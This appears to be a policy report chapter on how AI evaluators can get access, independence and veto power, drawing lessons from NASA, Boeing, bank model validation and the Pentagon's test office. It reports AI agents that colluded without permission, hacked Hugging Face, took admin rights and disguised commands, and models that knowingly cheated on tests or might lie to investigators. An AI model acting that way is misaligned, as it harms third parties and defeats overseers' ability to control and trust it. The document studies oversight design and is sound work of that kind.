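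A lab can remove most of these advantages by giving its evaluators standing access to the systems that hold the records, so that they draw their own samples. Refusing or withdrawing access should require the same signed notice to the board as delaying a report. An unanswered request should also pause the testing period, just as a shortage of chips would.

Evaluators could also misuse standing access to browse colleagues' private messages or search for embarrassing material unrelated to safety. The lab could log their searches and have an internal auditor review the logs afterward. The deployer should not see those logs during an evaluation, because they would reveal the evaluators' suspicions as clearly as a list of requests would.

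### What an AI evaluator needs to see

"Access to the model" can mean anything from a customer's account to a copy of the model itself. For each kind of access, the table gives one claim that an evaluator can't properly check without it.

| Access | A claim that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Queries: sending the model prompts and reading its answers | The model refuses nearly all requests for help with a poison |
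| A version without safety filters | The model doesn't know how to make the poison, as opposed to declining to say |
| The model's internal reasoning | The model broke a rule by mistake, not knowingly |
| Weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | A thief who retrained a stolen copy could not restore its dangerous abilities |
| Training records | The model had not seen the test questions during training |
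| Logs of internal use | The model has not tried to get around its restrictions while working for the company's own staff |
| Staff interviews | The testers followed the written procedure when the deadline was close |
| Enough time | The model stays within its instructions on a job that lasts two weeks |

Evaluators most often get query access, which can mislead them. A model may refuse a request because it lacks the knowledge, because it was trained to refuse, or because a separate filter blocked the answer. These causes can look identical from outside, but the risks differ, since a criminal may get past a filter but can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

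Many models write out internal reasoning before they answer. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, used this reasoning to study models that cheated on its tests. It showed that the models had recognized that users would not want them to cheat and did it anyway. The answers alone would have revealed only the cheating. Testers who can't read the reasoning have to guess at the rest, though it is imperfect evidence because a model might leave out what actually led to its behavior.

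Access to weights also allows a simple check that needs no AI expertise. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the digital fingerprint of the model that passed the safety tests with that of the released model. If the fingerprints differ, the company tested a different model from the one it released. It might have a harmless explanation, such as a late fix, but the auditor would know to ask for it.

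Documents can't replace interviews. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of daily practice found that staff often did not follow written procedures. An evaluator should be able to choose whom to interview and to talk to a tester without the tester's manager present. Otherwise the deployer can steer the interviews just as it can steer the records.

### The case for restricting access

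Labs have strong reasons to limit who can access their models and records. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safety training and run it anywhere, and the lab can't recall it. Descriptions of a monitoring system can help an attacker avoid it, and incident records show where the system has failed.

Each extra person with access adds some risk. In a hypothetical case where each person had a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights or losing control of an account, 20 people would add about a 2% chance per year. Even if everyone on an evaluation team is trustworthy, they should therefore not all hold copies of the weights. Security is a weaker reason to restrict access for in-house evaluators than for outsiders, because in-house evaluators already work within the company's security controls and no data has to leave the company.

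Gomez and colleagues sort information into four types so that access doesn't have to be all-or-nothing. They take this classification from earlier work on outside reviews of safety frameworks.

| Type | Examples | What it lets an auditor judge | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, policies | Who is responsible for each decision | Ordinary company systems |
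| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation | Whether a safeguard is well designed | Ordinary systems, with a confidentiality agreement and limits on handling documents |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Whether staff use the safeguard in practice | Controlled access, with supervised review of messages |
| Technical | Weights, system logs, raw test results | Whether the model and its technical safeguards work | A clean room, with time limits, rate limits and monitoring |

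Auditors also have different tiers of access. Generalists who check governance can read policies and finance records but not weights. Technical evaluators can see the most sensitive material, but only in a clean room, a secure workspace whose computers have no outside network connection and block copying, external drives and screen capture. For the most dangerous items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, the evaluator would have to visit a secure room at the company's headquarters.

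An organization can let an evaluator study a sensitive system under time limits and rate limits, which make it hard to extract a large amount of data. Apollo Research, a private safety lab, worked under both limits when it read the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to look for scheming.

These arrangements can also hamper honest work. Gomez and colleagues want a clean room to record everything the evaluator does. This guards against theft, but the deployer could use the recordings to see which logs interested the evaluator. A security team outside product and research should therefore hold the recordings. A rate limit can also restrict what an evaluator finds if the evaluator has only days to search millions of pages.

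Partial access can still be useful if the evaluator's conclusion reflects its limits. Working only from documents, METR once reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether an open model could be retrained to become dangerous. METR could recommend improvements to the method but not vouch for the model. Auditors call a conclusion backed by sufficient evidence "reasonable assurance" and a weaker one "limited assurance". Gomez and colleagues say that auditors who can't get technical access should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. Disclosing these gaps also makes secrecy less attractive to a deployer, because the board can see which safety claims nobody has checked.

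### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's August 2026 investigation is unusually open about how access shaped its findings. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test communicated without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let three investigators study the agents' behavior on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they did and did not receive.

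The investigators had six days on site, over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full internal reasoning. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI let the investigators use AI models for free to analyze the data, a benefit they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI also removed the filters that had blocked some of their analysis, and raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute to 400 million. If the average transcript ran to 5 million tokens, processing all 1,300 once would take nearly three hours at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one.

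OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to study 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The larger set changed their understanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work.

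The investigators also tested whether the new set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any evaluator could repeat this check with little effort. If 5% of the messages came from agents missing from the set, a sample of 100 would include at least one of those messages more than 99% of the time. But the check can't detect activity missing from both the messages and the transcripts, and OpenAI supplied both.

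The investigators could not use the model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the model under different conditions to see what would have changed its behavior. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI granted several requests, so the arrangement worked fairly well in this case, but it depended on the company's goodwill.

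The agreement limited them to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. It excluded questions about how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the company's own investigation was sound. According to The Decoder, METR had just argued that investigations of serious incidents should examine how training and deployment produced an agent's motives. The excluded questions were probably the most useful for preventing another attack.

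OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over computers that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or altered many messages, but they could not rule it out. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent also disguised a command it ran, though only in small experiments. An evaluator inside the company could reduce the risk of tampering if it had the authority to order a protected copy of the records as soon as an incident came to light.

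The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ran the other 5% or so of the agents. They warned that the model made mistakes, often accepted the agents' view of events uncritically, and might have lied to them without their noticing. With more time, they could have checked more of its work by hand. A model from another developer could also have reread a sample.

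OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but it agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the text notes it. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. These terms were better than those for METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had received sensitive information.

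The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions but admit that this pressure affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. No redaction rule would remove it. An in-house evaluator with a written right to the records would not need an invitation, though it would still be investigating its own employer.

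## Advising on a release or blocking it

Even if an evaluator has a secure post, enough money and full access to the records, the company can still release a model that the evaluator has failed. A veto would prevent that, but an evaluator that can block releases also approves every release it lets through. If one of those models causes harm, the evaluator has to investigate its own decision.

### Why inspectors general only advise

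US inspectors general can investigate nearly everything their agencies do, but the Inspector General Act of 1978 bars them from taking on "program operating responsibilities". An inspector general can report that a grant program wastes money, but can't run the program or decide who gets a grant.

Laguarda (2021) argues in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* that many inspectors general have overstepped their role by helping their agencies enforce rules against the public. In 1993 an appeals court refused to let the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general use a subpoena for a routine check on a railroad's taxes. But in 1997 the same court upheld a subpoena because the inspector general wanted to test how well an agency ran its program. In 2001 another court ruled that the Transportation Department's inspector general could not join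 the department's staff in enforcing truck safety rules, though Congress later widened that office's powers.

A lab's evaluator can rerun the deployer's tests to find out whether the deployer tests well. But if the evaluator takes over the testing, someone else has to check the evaluator's work.

Laguarda thinks joint enforcement gives inspectors general a stake in the agency's success and takes time away from oversight. Putting enforcers and auditors in separate teams doesn't solve this, because both teams answer to the same inspector general. He quotes John Roth, a former Homeland Security inspector general, on the perception of independence: "once you lose that, you can never be effective again".

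Laguarda reasons from the law and from theories of capture, and doesn't measure whether inspectors general who do enforcement are more lenient with their agencies. He acknowledges that working together can save money. His argument applies only partly to a veto, because blocking a launch is different from running a product. But a deployer that needs the evaluator's signature will ask early what would pass, and an evaluator that answers in detail will soon be helping to design the product.

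### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Investigators found that shuttle managers had too much control over the people checking their work, and that the program paid for its own safety staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent authority to set technical requirements and decide on every waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. FlightGlobal reporter Warwick quoted a board member as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

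This gives the authority less power than a veto over launches would. Program managers would still decide when to fly, but they could no longer waive a safety rule in order to fly.

NASA's first version gave the authority to individual experts called warrant holders. Each covered one system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or one field of engineering. They didn't report to program managers, and their funding came from a central pool. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had the same rank as a program manager, and headquarters settled disputes between the two. SpaceRef reported that a task group that reviewed NASA's return to flight in 2005 thought this arrangement met the board's intent because program budgets and schedules didn't constrain the authority.

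In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved technical authority into NASA's ordinary engineering departments. Engineers who knew a project well could then rule on its requirements, but some of them were also working on it. The engineering and program chains of command met only at the top of the agency. Before a flight, the technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the program manager certified that the program had met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied.

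NASA's *Technical Authority Process* shows how the agency tried to limit self-review, on the principle that an individual "cannot grade his or her own work". An engineer could hold technical authority and a systems engineering post on the same project, but could not be the decision-maker for boards that set or waived certain requirements.

The authority has to justify its directions too. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a set of training slides from one of its centers, tells engineers to explain why a design is right and say whether other engineers have reviewed it. Their answer should represent the view of the engineering community, which may differ from that of the individual who holds the authority.

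Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, employees can also challenge a decision formally by asking the agency to record a serious disagreement and have higher management decide it. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* cites the shuttle accidents as cases where such views did not reach the right people. Before Columbia's return, for example, managers declined to get pictures of the shuttle in orbit.

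The shuttle's 22 missions after Columbia without the loss of a crew are weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of 22 safe flights without the reform.

NASA launched two astronauts on Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024, after thrusters had failed on both earlier flights, which carried no crew. Several thrusters failed again, and the agency brought the capsule back empty. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said earlier investigations had stopped before finding the direct cause or had accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly". The later investigation also found that NASA's hands-off approach had left it without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently.

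NASA had a technical authority throughout this period, but investigators concluded that the culture of its commercial crew program "prioritized provider success over technical rigor" (SpaceQ, *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*). Isaacman said more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026). The power to refuse waivers does little good when engineers lack the information to see that a waiver is needed, or when everyone has grown used to the fault.

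The authority also depends on money and on support from senior leaders. In July 2025, NASA staff used Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration* to object to planned changes to the authority. They wanted any change to be for the sake of safety rather than in anticipation of budget cuts, according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. NASA replied that it would never compromise on safety, according to Chang's *Hundreds of NASA Employees, Past and Present, Sign Letter of Formal Dissent* (2025). Seven months later, the agency's outside safety panel saw staff departures, leadership changes and uncertain budgets as threats to NASA's oversight, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

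### Boeing's certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration lets some manufacturers' employees certify aircraft on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees check whether parts of a design meet federal rules and can withhold approval from those that don't. This gives them more direct power over a product than most evaluators in AI labs have, but Boeing employs them and sets their pay.

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the House transportation committee investigated how the aircraft had won approval. Its 2020 report described a 2013 Boeing meeting about MCAS, the flight-control software later involved in both crashes. Staff worried that calling the software a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent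 the FAA agreed.

The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey of these certifiers. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how many gave in, but it does show that many didn't feel safe using their formal power to refuse.

In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements still did not ensure the certifiers were independent enough. By then Congress had prohibited managers from harassing them or interfering with their work. An expert panel reported to the FAA in 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

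The FAA delegates safety checks to Boeing's engineers because it lacks the staff to check every part itself and because they know the aircraft best. A lab would have the same reasons to give its own testers a veto over releases. Boeing's experience suggests that before doing so, the lab should make sure the deployer doesn't control the testers' pay and promotion, since a veto gives the deployer more reason to pressure them.

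### Model validation in banks

Banks use statistical models to price loans, estimate losses and decide how much capital to hold. A bad model can make a risky business look safe, so large banks have staff who check models that other staff have built. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) set out how US regulators expected this to work. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

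Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. A skilled validator can't provide effective challenge if their bonus depends on the model's success or if managers ignore them.

Under the guidance, validators should generally not have built the model and should have no stake in whether it passed. If they found significant faults, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the faults were fixed. Risk-control staff were to have authority to restrict a model's use. They could also make temporary exceptions to the normal validation procedures, with safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use in the meantime.

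The regulators also warned against relying on complaints from the business staff who use a model, because those staff are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Separate reporting lines could help validators stay independent, but the regulators wanted independence "judged by actions and outcomes". One sign that validators had influence was a record of models the bank had changed after validation.

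A case at JPMorgan Chase soon showed how pressure could weaken such a system. In January 2012 the bank's reviewers, who had the power to refuse, approved a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of a trading portfolio close to its risk limits. The traders needed the approval urgently. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year. The bank's own investigation found signs that the reviewers had hurried under pressure and may have been more willing to overlook flaws.

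The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. Effective challenge remains in the new text, and still depends on expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They also now give "an urgent business need", rather than the 2011 example of a shortage of data, as an example of a reason to use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank considers the model's limitations and puts suitable controls in place.

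According to the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on its rigor rather than on how the bank organizes its risk staff. A separate department can indeed do poor work, but a board can check who sets the validators' pay much more easily than it can judge their rigor.

The new model risk management guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too novel and fast-changing. A bank that deploys an agent therefore has to choose its own controls. The regulators plan to ask for information on both technologies, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a July note from the consultancy CRA.

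### A borderline result a week before launch

Suppose a lab plans to release an AI agent in seven days. Its safety standard, set months earlier, allows the agent to exceed its instructions in at most 1% of jobs. In 400 simulated jobs the agent does so seven times, or 1.75%. The agent has failed the test, but if its true rate were exactly 1%, chance alone would produce seven or more violations in about 11% of such tests. Another 2,000 jobs would probably show whether the true rate is above 1%, but they would take ten days and delay the launch by three.

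An evaluator that can only advise reports the result and recommends waiting, but the deployer can still launch on time without giving a reason. This is roughly the position of the Pentagon's weapons testers, who report on a weapon but don't decide whether to buy it. Advice can still work if managers respect the evaluator, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra although its safety advisers have no veto. But advice is easy to ignore when managers are in a hurry.

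If the evaluator's advice requires a written answer, the deployer can't launch until it has replied and sent both the advice and the reply to the board. The deployer might write that seven violations could be bad luck and that it will monitor the agent closely. The board can then ask what the monitoring would catch. If the agent later deletes a customer's files, the documents show what the deployer knew and why it went ahead. This requirement delays the launch by perhaps a day, but a deployer with a weak answer can still launch.

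Another option is for the evaluator to place a hold on the agent's launch that only a named superior can lift, by signing a decision on the record. That person might let the launch go ahead for a few hundred customers, or without the agent's power to delete files, while the remaining tests run. The main difference from the first option is that if nobody acts, the launch is delayed instead of going ahead.

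Under a *full veto*, the company cannot release the agent until the evaluator is satisfied, and nobody in the company can overrule the evaluator. The launch slips by three days if the new tests go well. If the evaluator then asks for another month of tests, the company can only persuade it or replace it, so the dispute soon turns to whether the evaluator should keep its job.

| | If nobody acts | Who answers for a launch | Main weakness |
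|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Launch on time | The deployer | Managers can ignore it |
| Written answer | Launch waits for the reply | The deployer, with reasons on file | A poor answer is enough |
| Hold | Launch waits for the tests | The person who lifts the hold, or the evaluator if it clears the model | The superior may share the deployer's interests |
| Full veto | Launch waits for the evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator reviews its own approvals later |

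Under every option, the lab has to count the old and new tests together. If the agent's true rate is 1.75%, it would pass a 400-job test by luck about 17% of the time. If the deployer could repeat a failed test up to twice and keep the first pass, the chance would rise to about 43%. The bank regulators warned that people who like a result rarely ask for a second look, so a lab is likely to repeat failed tests more often than passed ones.

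### Delay, false alarms and competition

Whether to wait depends on who bears the cost of a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that the three-day delay would cost the lab $6 million, and that releasing an agent with a real fault would cause $40 million of damage, of which the lab would pay $10 million. If the evaluator puts the chance of a real fault at 40%, launching on time has an expected cost of $16 million in total but only $4 million to the lab. The lab would therefore be better off launching, even though the expected damage exceeds the cost of the delay.

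The power to lift a hold should therefore belong to someone who takes harm outside the company seriously and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. That makes the chief executive a poor choice, even though the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic take part in their companies' final decisions. A committee of outside directors would be better, provided one of them can answer within a day. A rival's launch puts pressure on whoever can lift the hold, including directors who own a lot of shares.

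False alarms also delay sound releases. In a lab with 20 releases a year, two of them dangerously flawed, an evaluator that catches 90% of the flawed models and wrongly fails 20% of the sound ones would stop between five and six releases a year, two-thirds of them sound. If each false alarm delayed a release by ten days, the lab would lose 36 days of release time a year. After a few false alarms, managers would start to treat every hold as a nuisance.

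Letting a superior lift holds helps only if the superior can tell false alarms from real ones. If the superior lifted half the holds at random, the number of flawed models reaching customers would rise from 0.2 to 1.1 a year. The superior therefore needs technical advice from someone who worked on neither the model nor the tests.

Delaying a release can also be dangerous, for example when the new version fixes a security flaw that criminals are already exploiting in the old one. The evaluator should then compare the new model with the one customers have now, as well as with the written standard, and the superior could release the fix with some of the agent's powers turned off. Such an exception needs an end date, as temporary exceptions did under the 2011 bank guidance, or the limited release may become permanent.

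A hold is probably the best of the four options for most serious risks. It prevents a launch by default without making the evaluator solely responsible for the business decision. A written answer is enough for minor faults that the lab can fix quickly after release, such as an agent that sometimes gives overconfident summaries.

A full veto makes sense for a few questions of fact. The evaluator could block any release if the lab skipped a required test or if the model differs from the one that passed. These facts are hard to dispute, and the deployer can remove the block by doing the missing work.

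An evaluator that can hold or veto a release also clears the models it doesn't stop, so if it investigates an incident involving one of them, it is still partly reviewing its own decision. Someone who took no part in the release decision should therefore lead the investigation. The lab should also record every hold, who lifted it and what the model did afterward. If a superior lifts 19 holds out of 20 and several of those models then cause trouble, the board should replace the superior. If none of them causes trouble over several years, the evaluator's standard is probably too strict.

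## Evaluators in government agencies that use AI

Government agencies often buy their AI from companies and use it on people who can't choose another provider. An agency's evaluator has to judge whether a system works well enough to help decide who gets a disability payment or whom the police question. In US civilian agencies, another employee of the same agency does this job. The Pentagon has a permanent test office that Congress created.

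### How an agency must test high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI use at most federal agencies. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21, replaced the previous administration's rules in April 2025. It does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its risk requirements.

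Those requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that many uses meet this definition, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, checking eligibility for benefits and screening job applicants. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the 2025 list omits some uses on the earlier list, such as copying a person's likeness without consent.

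Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessing it. An independent reviewer looks for gaps, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

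An agency can avoid these steps by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. If the system is in one of the presumed categories, an official must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it, and the agency must publish a summary. Having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself exempt a system from the rules.

Hiring shows how much room the high-impact category leaves for interpretation. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants, or to check quality before a job offer, probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That reading is defensible if the software only assists a recruiter. But a recruiter with 2,000 applications may read only the 50 that the software ranks highest,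 in which case the ranking decides the outcome for the other 1,950 applicants.

### The reviewer inside the agency

OMB requires the independent reviewer to work for the agency and to have had no involvement in developing the system. This prevents developers from reviewing their own system, but the reviewer can still come from the office that wants to use it. When an agency buys a finished product, the rule excludes almost nobody on its staff, because almost none of them took part in developing it. OMB also doesn't specify who picks the reviewer, how much time the reviewer gets, or what happens to a reviewer who displeases the program's managers.

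The reviewer's comments go into the assessment and to the official who accepts the risk. That official doesn't have to answer them, so the reviewer has less power than a lab evaluator whose advice requires a written reply. OMB encourages agencies to let the people accountable for a program's results accept its risks. These people know what the program needs and will take the blame if it fails, but they are also the ones deploying the system.

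OMB does not require agencies to publish the reviewer's comments, so outsiders can't tell how often a review has changed or stopped a system. An agency could strengthen the role at little cost by choosing reviewers from outside the program's chain of command and sending their comments, with the program's reply, to the agency's AI governance board. Large agencies already have such a board, chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent official and including privacy and civil rights staff.

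Staff shortages may weaken these checks more than the wording of the rules does. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department technology official said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). A department without enough staff to supervise its AI's output will also struggle to spare a skilled employee to review the next system.

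### Chief AI officers

Each agency must have a chief AI officer, who promotes the use of AI and oversees its risks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The same officer also sets up the independent review process, oversees compliance with the risk rules and can waive those rules. An agency may give the post to its existing chief information officer, who may already run the systems under review.

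One argument for combining the jobs is that an officer who only looked for risks would get no credit for a tool that paid claims sooner, and might block too much. Program staff may also bring problems earlier to someone who wants their project to succeed. But the success of an officer with both jobs depends partly on how much AI the agency adopts, and each strict review slows adoption. OpenAI created a similar conflict when it put one vice president in charge of both research and safety.

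Waivers worsen the conflict. Under OMB's rules, a chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must explain the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days, renew it each year and publish a summary. These steps guard reasonably well against secret or forgotten waivers, but no one with less interest in adoption has to approve them.

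Pilot programs are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and they are limited in scale and duration. OMB sets no maximum for either. An agency could therefore run a small, cautious trial or a year-long pilot across a whole region before completing an impact assessment.

The Department of Homeland Security's new AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). One of those bans covers improper large-scale surveillance. In the same month, the department's immigration enforcement agency awarded a $125 million contract for services that would allow it to monitor a million people. The agency said it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

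Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer can waive a ban without setting an end date, notifying Congress or getting a review from the privacy or civil rights offices. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the officer waives one of OMB's own requirements. But those conditions don't clearly protect a ban that the department imposed on itself.

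### The Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has much firmer legal protection. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The director is nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, as MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* notes. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, and must give Congress an annual report with an unclassified version.

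The military services run most of the tests themselves, through organizations separate from the managers who buy the weapons. The director's staff review the test plans and results for programs on an oversight list. They assess whether a weapon works in realistic conditions, with the troops who will use it, rather than whether it meets the terms of its contract.

In December 2024 the office issued DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its most useful rule for other evaluators is that testers must keep some data from the developer. The manual separates four sets of data.

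| Data | Use | Can the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Helps the developer adjust the model during training | Yes |
| Test | Lets developer and testers measure the finished model in the same way | Yes |
| Independent test | Measures how the model will perform in operation | No |

The independent test set must share no examples with the other data sets, and it must include unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a model that spots enemy vehicles was trained mostly on pictures taken in deserts. It may score 97% on a shared test set from the same source but 70% on withheld pictures taken in snow and forest. The developer never sees the withheld pictures, so it can't tune the model to pass the second test.

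Under the manual, test organizations should also seek contract terms that give them the trained model, the training data and the settings the developer used. This is far more than OMB requires for a civilian agency. However, the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, which has advanced faster than other kinds of AI since then, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The office thought the test procedures for them were not mature enough.

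### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and he estimated that the reorganization would save $300 million a year.

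He also put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official whom the Senate had not confirmed for the post, in charge of the office and its reorganization. A confirmed director, Amy Henninger, took office on March 23, 2026, according to her official biography, DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. For nearly ten months, the office had a head chosen by the department it evaluates, while that department cut the office's staff.

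GAO's audit of the results, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), shows that civilian posts fell to 30 in June 2025 and recovered to 45 by January 2026. The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so the cuts don't explain the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, each authorized post now covers almost four programs, up from about two.

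The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know well. The order also ended contractor support, and because a contractor managed the office's test data, staff lost access to the data for about two months. The office abolished a unit whose work included emerging technologies, while two new units, for cyber and space, regained staff faster than most others. The office's deputy directors had ranked roughly equal to two-star generals, and their replacements have much less standing with the commanders who want a weapon approved, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

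The reorganization streamlined some processes, and GAO identified no faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. This is only mildly reassuring because GAO was concerned about "undocumented" faults, and an office with fewer testers will document fewer faults whether or not weapons get worse.

The phrase "non-statutory functions" shows the limits of the office's legal protection. The law guaranteed the office's existence and its annual report, but not its staff numbers or its work on programs that the law doesn't name. Many newer weapons go through a fast-track purchasing route outside the office's formal mandate, and only 15 of roughly 110 such projects were on its oversight list in February 2026. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid testing. If a lab guaranteed its evaluator a post and a report but not a minimum team size, the team could be cut in the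 same way.

Congress responded by requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. That helps, although the secretary still decides how much to request. Congress also ordered a report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026.

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a proactive measure to strengthen "operational security". That explanation is hard to accept, because the Project on Government Oversight (POGO) found on August 17 that anyone with the address could still open the files on the same website. POGO republished them. In a letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), two Democratic members of the armed services committees pointed out that the reports had always been unclassified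 and asked for them to be restored.

Quade insisted in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had kept its objectivity and independence. The same report includes plans to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractors' tests, the Pentagon's tests during development and the final operational tests. GAO has also urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier. But testers who have advised a developer for two years are partly reviewing their own work, which makes the withheld data more important.

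### Audits of AI already in use

Auditors from outside an agency usually arrive later but can publish what they find. An early example is the Netherlands Court of Audit's 2022 review of nine algorithms used by the Dutch government. The auditors checked each one against basic requirements for governance, data and model quality, privacy, and computer security. Three met all the requirements. The other six had problems including weak control over performance, possible bias, and the risk of unauthorized access. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in an algorithm that predicted where crimes were likely to happen.

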